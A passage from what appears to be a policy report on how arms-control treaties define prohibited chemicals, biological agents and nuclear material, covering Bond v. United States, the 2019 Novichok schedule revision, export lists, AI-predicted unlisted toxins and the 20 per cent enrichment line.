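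The figure of 10,000 is a weak objection, because the decision concerns what police may spray and does not affect farms or pharmacies. The complaint about vagueness is fairer, since police chemists have no official list to check a compound against. But a list would have left police free to use any compound invented later, and the members stressed in their preamble that the convention's bans go beyond listed chemicals.

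The OPCW's members were also able to decide the matter over Russia's opposition, because each has one vote (OPCW, 2021) and a two-thirds majority is enough when consensus fails. The biological convention has no standing body with that power.

### Bond v. United States

The chemical convention requires its members to pass criminal laws against what it bans, and the US Congress did so by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word. *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (Rietiker, 2014) traces a case that tested this law to a "lurid domestic dispute." Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. Bond took one toxic chemical from her employer, bought another online, and repeatedly spread them on the friend's car door handles, front door knob and mailbox. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors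 charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* acknowledges that Bond was guilty on a literal reading of the statute. Her chemicals could do people permanent harm, and hurting a rival is not a peaceful purpose. The appeals court upheld the conviction but complained that the statute made every kitchen cupboard in America a potential chemical weapons cache. That somewhat overstates the definition's reach, because drain cleaner is exempt unless its owner intends to hurt somebody with it, though even a small bottle counts once the owner has that intent.

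All nine Supreme Court justices voted in June 2014 to overturn the conviction, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a case. He found the definition ambiguous because it was improbably broad, because a literal reading would have serious consequences, and because it came from a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism. In the United States, the individual states handle ordinary assaults. Roberts wanted a clear indication that Congress had intended to take over part of that work, and found none.

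Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the statute plainly covered what Bond had done, and that the majority had rewritten it so that nobody could now tell exactly what it prohibited. He called the rewriting "gruesome surgery" and thought the statute would probably not survive as a basis for prosecuting anyone (Denniston, 2014, *Opinion analysis*). Scalia voted to free Bond on constitutional grounds instead, arguing that the power to make a treaty does not include the power to pass any law that would carry it out. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this opinion in full and Justice Samuel Alito in part.

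Scalia was too pessimistic about future prosecutions. In 2020 a federal judge sentenced a Missouri man to 12 years under the same statute for trying to buy a highly poisonous chemical on the dark web. The complaint about the boundary was stronger, because the majority gave no clear test for when a local assault becomes a chemical attack.

Ten chemical weapons experts, four of whom had helped negotiate the convention, had supported the government in a brief to the court (Donovan, 2013, *Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiators and Experts, Amici Curiae*). According to a summary republished by the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for the powers of the states, they mainly argued that the convention obliges governments to apply its bans to individuals like Bond, whatever their motive or the impact of their actions. That position can also be defended on practical grounds. If Congress had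 set a minimum quantity or level of harm, it would have kept cases like Bond's out of federal court, but it would also have told terrorists how much they could safely hold.

The Casar-Sanders bill on superintelligence likewise combines a broad definition with long prison terms, so an American court might narrow it in the same way. But Roberts relied heavily on the states' role in punishing assault, and that role would matter less for an industry that does business nationwide.

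### The dispute over defined terms

Russia had been asking for definitions since long before the vote on aerosols. When the members of the biological convention set up the Ad Hoc Group in 1994, Russia's price for agreeing was that its mandate include "definitions of terms and objective criteria". Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, describes what Russia then proposed:

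- The protocol would define more than a dozen terms from the convention, among them "biological agent", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict".
- The list of agents that other delegations wanted as a guide for declarations would become a complete list of the threats.
- A laboratory holding less than a set quantity of a germ or toxin would be presumed to comply, and one holding more would be presumed to have something to explain.

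Under these proposals, a laboratory manager would know how much was allowed, and an inspector would have something to measure. According to the Ad Hoc Group's 1999 draft, some delegations considered definitions indispensable for verification. Without them, inspectors might have to argue at every site about what the treaty means.

According to the same draft, other delegations replied that defining the terms of Article I would amend the convention without going through its amendment procedure. Rissanen adds that some feared creating loopholes. Ward calls these loopholes "safe harbors", meaning amounts and activities that nobody could challenge even if the purpose was to make weapons. Safe harbors are a serious drawback in biology, where a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people. An outraged Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had violated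 the convention only because it did not know what the words meant.

The draft's definition of "hostile purposes" bears out the fear, because it shows how an attempt to clarify a general term can narrow it. The definition covers a state's use of biological weapons against people, animals or plants in another state with which it is not at war. Article I mentions armed conflict separately, so it would still have covered weapons meant for wartime. But the definition would have left out attacks by terrorist groups, which are not states, and attacks by governments on their own citizens. It was in brackets, and the group had not discussed it at its two most recent sessions.

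Ward believes Russia wanted to protect a weapons programme that was still running. He was negotiating against Russia, and the proposals alone don't prove the motive. But they would have created the same gaps whoever had proposed them.

The dispute was mainly between Russia and Western delegations. China, Iran and Pakistan listed definitions among the unresolved issues in May 2001, but they and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries, put more effort into loosening export controls and obtaining technical help. In 2000, Arms Control Today still reported disagreement over which terms to define and what role threshold quantities should have. Tóth tried to settle the matter in his March 2001 compromise text by defining "biological and toxin weapons" and the permitted purposes. Ward says these definitions merely repeated Article I. This avoided narrowing the ban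 but did not satisfy Russia.

The United States ended the talks on 25 July 2001 by withdrawing its support for a protocol. Ward argues that they would have failed anyway, because the group needed consensus and several countries were refusing to agree to a text until their demands were met. Russia's demands included definitions, while those of China, Iran and Pakistan were mostly about export controls and the rules for investigations. Rissanen, reporting from the session that ended in May, was more hopeful, writing that about forty countries supported Tóth's text and that even the reluctant ones were beginning to comment on it. One of the main worries was the silence of the American delegation. Dando and Whitby (2025) cite the 2010 recollections of its head, Donald Mahley, who complained that many Western delegations had treated the chemical convention as a model for the protocol, and said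 that a protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders. Definitions were a real obstacle, but they seem unlikely to have caused the collapse.

The members' current effort is more modest. In 2022 they set up a working group to examine seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This agreement is provisional, since no member is committed to any part of the text until all accept the whole. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report will go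 to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

Agreement in December would still not create an inspectorate. The draft would create one mechanism to review science and another to promote international cooperation, and its text on verification deals with what future discussions might cover. The argument about definitions could also return. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's creation did not replace the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate, which includes definitions. In December 2022 Russia proposed new talks on a binding protocol with lists of germs, toxins and equipment.

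### Wording, inspection and political will

Better wording would not have stopped the Soviet programme. The thresholds Russia later proposed might even have helped to hide it by exempting small laboratories from challenge. Inspectors would have had a better chance of stopping it, but they might still have failed. As Ward points out, equipment for a devastating attack could fit in a single room, and almost all of it has civilian uses.

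Terms such as "protective" and "law enforcement" leave gaps in the definitions, so a government can sincerely stretch a permitted purpose. Inspection does not close these gaps. Everyone knew that Russian forces had used a gas in the theatre, and an inspector's report would not have settled whether the convention allowed it. Members of the chemical convention narrowed their gap with a vote, but members of the biological convention have not agreed on how far "protective" extends.

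The problem in Bond's case arose because Congress had put the treaty's broad definition into a criminal statute. That breadth lets diplomats object to a new poison, but it is awkward in criminal law, where a defendant may go to prison and a judge has to say exactly what is forbidden. Congress could have kept the treaty's definition for governments and companies and written a narrower offence for individuals, though the experts who backed the prosecution would have said this fell short of what the convention requires.

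A separate problem is that governments often lack the political will to use the tools they already have. Any member of the chemical convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Only Russia has used the biological convention's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. In 2022 it filed a complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

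## What do the chemical schedules add, and how are they changed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules mainly determine what members have to declare and which sites inspectors visit. The general-purpose criterion defines what counts as a weapon. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the schedules, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A chemical can therefore be a weapon without being on a schedule, as chlorine was at Douma, and a scheduled chemical can be lawful, as phosgene is in a plastics factory.

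The schedules are necessary because inspectors could not tell from the criterion alone where to start. Almost every factory, farm and hospital holds something toxic, and the OPCW could not ask all of them to account for it. The schedules list a manageable set of chemicals, and a plant manager can check whether a chemical is listed without judging anyone's intentions.

### What each schedule requires

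The drafters sorted chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much civil industry uses them. The OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that the verification rules are stricter for riskier chemicals. Each schedule has one part for toxic chemicals and another for their precursors. The criteria for inclusion are guidelines that members take into account, so a chemical doesn't have to meet all of them.

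The figures in the table come from the convention's Verification Annex. The text of *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VI* is from the American government's US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and the texts of *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VII* and *Annex on Implementation and Verification Part VIII* are from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
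|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for inclusion | A history as a weapon, or a high risk of becoming one | A significant risk as a weapon or as an important ingredient of one | A history as a weapon, or a risk as a weapon or ingredient |
| Civil use | Little or none | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Possibly in large commercial quantities |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | BZ, a hallucinogen | Phosgene |
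| Ceiling per country | One tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time, and one tonne acquired in a year | None | None |
| Who declares | All producers except research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories making under 100 grams a year | Sites with a plant that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites with a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year |
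| Routine inspection | Every declared facility | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Trade with non-members | Forbidden | Forbidden since 2000 | Allowed with assurances about the end use |

The Schedule 1 rules go beyond monitoring. A member may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, not for ordinary industry or farming. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres. Inspectors can check that limit without judging the owner's intent. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and approved research, medical and pharmaceutical sites may each make the same amount. When one member sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must normally notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass it on to a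 third country.

Even below the one-tonne ceiling, the types and quantities of chemicals a government holds must fit their purpose, so holding 900 kilograms of sarin with no good reason would break the convention. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year is below the reporting threshold and has nothing to declare, but if the owner means to put the chemical in shells, the stock is a chemical weapon. Under the thresholds Russia proposed for the biological convention, anyone below them would be presumed to be complying. The chemical convention makes no such presumption.

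Schedules 2 and 3 don't limit how much industry can make, but they require it to report its activities. A Schedule 2 plant declares whether it uses the chemical on site, sells it at home or exports it, and where possible what the final products are. Inspectors check that the figures are right, that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden use and that the site holds no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical. They give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no more than four days. For Schedule 3 plants, they give at least five days' notice and stay no more than 24 hours.

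The convention also limits how often inspectors can visit a country's larger and less sensitive plants. For Schedule 3 sites and sites making unlisted chemicals, the yearly maximum is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive up to eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive up to 20, an average of at most one per site every 50 years.

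That formula includes sites making unlisted chemicals because the convention also partly covers chemicals outside the schedules. According to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, members also list sites that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in known chemical weapons. The OPCW can use these lists to see where a country has factories that might be converted to weapons production, but they would not reveal a small workshop making an unlisted poison.

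Even a rule expressed in tonnes needs its terms defined. According to the WTO, the global trade body, importing and exporting countries reported different amounts for the same trade, partly because members had no shared understanding of "import" and "export". In 2008 they agreed to define both terms by physical movement, solely for these declarations.

### One entry for a whole family

Some entries name a single chemical. Others describe a family, with a fixed core and a range of groups that can be attached to it at certain positions. Under a rule in the Annex, every possible combination of those groups counts as listed unless the schedule expressly exempts it, so a short list can cover many chemicals. For example, a hypothetical entry with three positions and ten possible groups at each would cover 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, chemicals.

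A family entry can also cover chemicals that nobody has made yet. The 2019 revision of the schedules added two large families of nerve agents. The official text, in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), gives an example from each, with a note that neither has a known number in the Chemical Abstracts Service registry, the standard catalogue of chemical substances. The treaty's members could not have used either example if they had been limited to chemicals with a catalogue number.

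Families of chemicals are harder to use than single entries, because a customs officer can look up one name or number but needs some chemistry to work out whether an unfamiliar compound belongs to a family. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (Alvira, 2022) describes a proposal by the chemist Stefano Costanzi and the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz to make more use of families, both in the schedules and in export controls. Costanzi and Koblentz recognise the difficulty and want a searchable database that would let people who are not chemists check whether a compound belongs to a family, which no single tool did in 2022.

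A family can also be too wide. Before the 2019 revision, the US Department of Commerce asked the public whether the proposed additions would interfere with legitimate business. *The CWC Schedules*, a statement by Costanzi, Crowley and Dando to the convention's 2023 review conference, recommends replacing some single entries with families and shrinking some of the existing families. A single entry can be too narrow, because it leaves out close relatives of the named chemical. Those relatives still count as weapons if someone intends to use them as weapons, so the gap affects reporting and inspection but not the ban itself.

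### How members change the schedules

Amending one of the convention's articles is very difficult. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV*, a third of the members must first support holding an amendment conference. The amendment then takes effect only if a majority of all members vote for it, none vote against it, and every member that voted for it ratifies it.

The annexes have a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes, which members must use for any change to the schedules:

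1. Any member can send a proposal to the Director-General, the head of the OPCW, who passes it on to the others.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates its consequences.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adopting or rejecting it.
4. Members have 90 days after receiving the recommendation to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
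5. If even one member objects, the conference of all members decides the matter at its next session. It looks for consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough.
6. The Director-General notifies members of the decision. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later.

One objection therefore cannot block a change, but it can delay it and force a debate. A member can also object when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, which gives the proposal a second hearing. Once approved, a change binds every member, including those that voted against it. The Director-General confirmed in a statement to the 2019 conference that no member needed to ratify the changes (OPCW, 2019).

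Governments rarely agree to let others change their obligations in this way. They probably accept it more easily here because a new schedule entry doesn't change what counts as a chemical weapon. It adds paperwork, inspections and trade restrictions, and for Schedule 1 chemicals a limit on quantity.

If a proposal took all the time allowed and nobody objected, the three main periods would total 360 days. The last 180 days are notice, giving governments and companies time to prepare.

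The members had used the simplified procedure before they first changed a schedule. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records two additions to the Verification Annex, from 1999 and 2005. The first relaxed the notice rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1 that is also useful in diagnostic tests. The original rules required 30 days' notice before any shipment between countries. Members can now give notice as late as the time of transfer if the shipment is for medical or diagnostic use and contains 5 milligrams or less. The second concerned converting former weapons factories to civilian use.

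### Salisbury and the 2019 revision

Members have revised the schedules only once, to add the nerve agents known as Novichoks and some unrelated chemicals. The Soviet Union developed several families of Novichoks during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not ask for them to be scheduled, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new kind of weapon. When the convention opened for signature in 1993, Schedule 1 therefore omitted some of the most dangerous nerve agents then known.

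Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet programme who became a whistleblower, later described the Novichok agents in a book. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, but no public information could confirm what the agents were or where they came from (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). Russia has consistently denied researching or producing them.

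On 4 March 2018, somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a perfume bottle that contained a Novichok. Sturgess sprayed some on her wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the Salisbury attack. Russia denies involvement.

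The poison was not on any schedule, but using it was still a violation. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The organisation's report called it a toxic chemical and did not use the word "Novichok".

According to Kelle, who worked at the OPCW at the time, Guatemala was the first member to suggest a revision, on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a revision, but under Article XV only a member can propose one. In May the Director-General asked the scientific advisers for a report on new nerve agents, and they recommended considering whether the schedules should change.

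Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a joint proposal on 16 October 2018. It covered two of the Novichok families that Mirzayanov had described, one of which included the agent reportedly used in Salisbury.

**The Russian proposal** followed on 29 November, with five groups of chemicals in one package. The first two were narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal, and the third was a single chemical, another Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, an unrelated class of chemicals that affect the nervous system in a similar way. The United States had researched them for military use during the Cold War but never made weapons from them. The fifth contained chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks but whose structures differed from Mirzayanov's.

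The Executive Council approved the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, the last of its 90 days. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not oppose the decision. On 25 February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of its five groups did not meet the Schedule 1 requirements. Many delegations would have been content with the other four, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily report from the members' annual conference.

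On 9 April, Russia objected to adopting the joint proposal and Burundi objected to rejecting the Russian one, so both proposals went to the November conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal.

The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. According to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), the adoption took a few seconds. No delegation asked to speak, and the gavel fell once for both decisions.

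The four new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Two each cover a large family of Novichoks, one covers a single Novichok, and one covers two families of carbamates.

The applause came during an otherwise bad-tempered conference. On the same day, Russia and China objected to the OPCW's draft budget. The United States suspected them of trying to stop the organisation from identifying the users of chemical weapons, and called for a vote. Kelle describes the agreement on the schedules as a "temporary island of cooperation". One reason they agreed may be that listing a chemical does not accuse anyone of having used it. The amended Annex doesn't contain the word "Novichok". Each side also got something it had asked for, and Russia could point to the American research on carbamates.

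After the change, members had to declare facilities working with the new chemicals unless the exemption for small laboratories applied. The OPCW also added data on some of these chemicals to the reference database that its laboratories use to identify samples. Kelle could not establish how many countries had anything to declare.

Costanzi and Koblentz point out that states did not have to declare a demolished facility under the new entries. In April 2018, a month after Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany research centre, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks were developed. Russia said it was doing so because it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. If the buildings were gone by June 2020, the OPCW would have learned nothing from the new entries about what had happened there.

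### What critics say was left out

In their April 2020 article, Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the revision but found it incomplete. They wanted the entry for a single Novichok expanded to cover a family, because its close relatives were still unlisted and a weapons programme could develop one of them. They also noted that the revision left out many carbamates and all of another Novichok family from Mirzayanov's book.

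The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned that August, less than three months after the new entries took effect. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and tests on samples from Navalny identified a nerve agent not listed on any of the schedules. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several chemicals added in June. According to Alvira, the 2019 revision had concentrated on Novichoks with one type of chemical branch, while the agent used on Navalny apparently had another. Costanzi and Koblentz had wanted to close this kind of gap.

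Three years later, Costanzi, Crowley and Dando listed further omissions. The revision had added no precursors for the new agents. The schedules contained only one chemical that acts on the central nervous system, BZ, and only two biological toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. They contained no bioregulators, substances the body makes to control its own functions that could be harmful in the wrong dose.

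These gaps matter less than they would in a treaty that banned only listed chemicals. The poison used on Navalny was already illegal, and the laboratories identified it. Listing it would have helped inspectors and export officials, who need to know what to look for. It would also have required governments to report any they held, though a government planning a secret poisoning would not have declared its supply. The schedules are also poorly suited to preventing assassinations, since most of their thresholds are in kilograms or tonnes, and the poison in Salisbury fitted in a perfume bottle.

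Kelle also points out the limits of using a list to implement a general ban. He recommends that members reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion, and asks whether they are willing to develop new tools to deal with attacks on individuals. Costanzi, Crowley and Dando want members to write guidelines for judging whether "types and quantities" fit a purpose. Governments and companies would then have a clearer idea of what needs explaining when a chemical isn't on any schedule.

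### The Australia Group's export lists

Some governments also keep shared lists of exports that need a licence, which they coordinate through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985. Australia proposed it after investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought many of the ingredients from ordinary suppliers abroad. By Alvira's count, 42 countries take part. The lists cover chemical precursors, biological agents and equipment with both civilian and weapons uses.

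The group has no treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Participants agree on changes by consensus, then each puts them into effect through its own export laws. The consensus rule formally gives any one government a stronger veto than it has under Article XV, where an objection only sends a proposal to the conference. But agreement is easier in practice because the participants have similar aims and neither Russia nor China is among them. Changes also don't have to go through a fixed sequence of waiting periods.

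After the Salisbury poisoning, the group added precursors to its list, whereas the revision of the convention's schedules added none. But neither the list nor the revised schedules covered the type of agent later used on Navalny, so an informal procedure like the group's does not make up for missing information.

Its membership is narrower, so companies in the rest of the world may be unable to buy a chemical because of a list their governments had no say in. The convention's schedules are slower to change, but all 193 members have a say in them.

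An exporter who wants to sell a chemical on an export list has to apply for a licence. Officials then ask who the buyer is and what the chemical is for, so a listing does not necessarily stop a sale. Like the schedules, the list identifies which cases to examine, and someone still has to assess the purpose.

### AI and chemicals that nobody has listed

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that a commercial AI model for discovering drugs could also propose poisons. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known chemical warfare agents.

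These were computer predictions of toxicity, which can be wrong, and the researchers did not make the molecules. Even an accurate prediction does not supply the ingredients, equipment or skill needed to produce a weapon. But the experiment showed that the number of candidate poisons could grow far faster than any committee could assess them. The convention's members had taken 600 days to add four entries, most of which covered chemicals that specialists had known about for years.

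The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and met throughout 2025. Its March 2026 report estimates that thousands of potential relatives of known chemical warfare agents fall outside the current controls and might be similarly lethal. AI could help someone find them. It could also weaken one of the older barriers to making chemical weapons, the practical experience that chemists build up over years, because software can now help with planning and automated laboratories can do some of the work.

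The ban still covers a new poison that no schedule lists, but such poisons make verification harder. Inspectors look for scheduled chemicals in particular, and companies screen orders against lists. If the number of plausible unlisted agents grows, a clean result from either check becomes less reassuring.

Family entries would help with the close relatives. The guidelines for Schedule 1 also allow members to list a chemical that nobody has used as a weapon, for example if its structure is closely related to that of a listed chemical and they can expect it to have comparable properties. A prediction from an AI model might help support such a listing, although Russia's fifth group shows that a proposal can fail if the evidence is weak. A new class of poison would be harder to anticipate, because no existing family would be close enough to extend.

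The working group recommends that the OPCW explore using similar tools for defence. The tools could map the chemicals around known agents, estimate how toxic and stable those chemicals are, and predict how they would appear to detection equipment. The tools could also reveal what the report calls "blind spots" in the schedules, where someone might avoid the controls by using unlisted ingredients.

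That work would raise the same problem Western governments faced with Novichoks, because a catalogue of dangerous unlisted chemicals would help both inspectors and anyone looking for a weapon. The OPCW could keep the catalogue confidential and use it to prepare its laboratories. But to put the chemicals on a schedule, member states would have to publish an entry describing them. An entry covering a broad family might reveal less about which of its chemicals are the most dangerous, but it would still identify the family.

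Remote laboratories are also becoming more common, and they let customers send instructions to automated equipment without handling any materials. The working group concludes that records of who buys chemicals and equipment may show only part of the activity in such cases. It discusses having the companies that run these services check who their users are and what they want to make.

Lists would be useful for those checks, because software can compare a proposed molecule with a schedule much more easily than it can assess a customer's intentions. But a filter that checked only for scheduled chemicals would miss unlisted poisons. The working group therefore recommends that the OPCW also develop warning signs of misuse, including work on new toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, and update them as the technology changes.

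## How do nuclear regimes define bomb material and the bomb?

So many chemicals can poison people that the chemical convention's schedules can never be complete. All known nuclear explosives, by contrast, need plutonium, enriched uranium or the rarer uranium-233, which are difficult and expensive to make. Governments have therefore been able to build the nuclear regime on two definitions. One covers the material, which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may own for civil purposes if they account for it to the IAEA. The other covers the finished device, which most countries may not have for any reason.

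Unlike the definition of a chemical weapon, the definitions of bomb material and the bomb do not depend on purpose. A civil stock of plutonium comes under inspection simply because it is plutonium.

### Special fissionable material

Article XX of the IAEA's 1956 Statute calls the material "special fissionable material". The term covers plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and anything that contains them. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ slightly in mass. Most reactors rely on uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise that share.

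The Statute counts uranium as "enriched" if its share of these isotopes is higher than in nature, so the fuel in an ordinary nuclear power station, at 3 to 5 per cent, is special fissionable material. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are classed separately as source material. They cannot fuel a bomb as they are, but a reactor or an enrichment plant can turn them into material that might. Inspection covers both classes, but not ore still at the mine.

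This category is too wide to show inspectors which material poses the greatest risk, so the IAEA grades the material in its Safeguards Glossary (current edition 2022). Direct-use material is material that someone could make into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further or converting it in a reactor. It includes uranium-233, plutonium containing less than 80 per cent plutonium-238, and high-enriched uranium, which contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235. All other nuclear material is indirect-use material, including low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to less than 20 per cent.

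Each type of material also has a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device.

| Material | Grade | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
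| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes |

For enriched uranium, the figures refer to the uranium-235 inside the material, not to its total weight.

Inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity or more from a plant during an accounting period. How often they need to inspect depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take one to three weeks for pure compounds of high-enriched uranium and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so the 20 per cent line between the two affects the timing of inspections as well as the size of a significant quantity.

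Because holding a significant quantity is not an offence, civil stocks can be very large. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, or over 5,000 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. Governments can negotiate to turn such figures into legal limits, as in the 2015 nuclear deal that capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent.

Inspectors look for a violation called diversion. For countries with the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of members without nuclear weapons, the IAEA defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, if 10 kilograms of plutonium are missing and the government cannot explain where they went, the IAEA can start from the gap in the accounts without having to prove that anyone was building a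 bomb.

Accounts have gaps for innocent reasons too. Some material sticks inside pipes and filters, where operators have to estimate the amount, and every measurement has a margin of error. Accounting also works only on material that inspectors know about. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some countries with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA began paying more attention to whether declarations were complete. A model protocol adopted in 1997 gave it further powers to obtain information and visit sites in countries that accept the protocol.

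### Adding to the list

The Statute lets the IAEA's Board of Governors, a smaller body of member states, add other fissionable materials to the definition. But under the comprehensive agreements, an addition binds only the countries that accept it, whereas a change to the chemical schedules binds every member.

Neptunium and americium, two radioactive elements that form in reactor fuel, do not count as special fissionable material, although the IAEA recognises that neptunium can sustain fission and that americium may be usable in an explosive device. In 1999, the IAEA's Board judged that the risk from neptunium was considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and that americium then posed practically none. It chose a voluntary monitoring scheme, and the agency wrote to 39 countries asking about their stocks, exports and separation work.

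This let the Board avoid a formal change that some countries might have refused, and it gave inspectors some warning if the risk grew. It also lets a country separate neptunium without the accounting duties that apply to plutonium. The gap has mattered little so far, because few countries separate either element in quantity. The nuclear list has stayed nearly complete for seventy years because so few materials are physically suitable for a bomb, but the amounts and percentages have not held up as well.

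### A worked example at 20 per cent

Suppose that a fuel store holds 125 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent. To find out how much of a significant quantity that is, an accountant first works out the uranium-235 content:

125 kg × 0.1975 = 24.7 kg of uranium-235

The uranium in the store is low-enriched, so one significant quantity would contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The store holds 24.7 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of that amount.

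Now suppose that the same 125 kilograms were enriched to exactly 20 per cent:

125 kg × 0.20 = 25 kg of uranium-235

This is high-enriched uranium, for which a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the store holds one significant quantity. Its uranium-235 content has risen by about 300 grams, just over 1 per cent, but the number of significant quantities has tripled.

The 20 per cent line is a convention. Uranium's usefulness in a weapon rises gradually with enrichment, and no physical change at 20 per cent explains the jump. The IAEA has a smoother measure, the effective kilogram, which it uses for other purposes, such as deciding which sites count as nuclear facilities. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. By that measure, the two stores hold 125 × 0.1975² = 4.88 and 125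 × 0.20² = 5.00 effective kilograms, which reflects the difference between them much more fairly.

A sharp line still has practical advantages. Inspectors can measure enrichment with instruments, operators know in advance which rules apply, and a government cannot easily claim to have misunderstood a percentage. But engineers design right up to the line. Many developers of new reactors have chosen fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, because more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier and 20 per cent would put the fuel in the more sensitive class. If a treaty drew a similar line for AI, such as a limit on training compute, developers would probably gather just beneath it.

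### How 20 per cent became the line

The number comes from an American export policy. After President Dwight Eisenhower offered in December 1953 to share civil nuclear technology with other countries, officials had to decide what fuel the United States could safely send abroad with its research reactors. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the answer to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. His instructions were to export only material "of less than weapons grade", but he noted that nobody had officially determined where weapons grade began.

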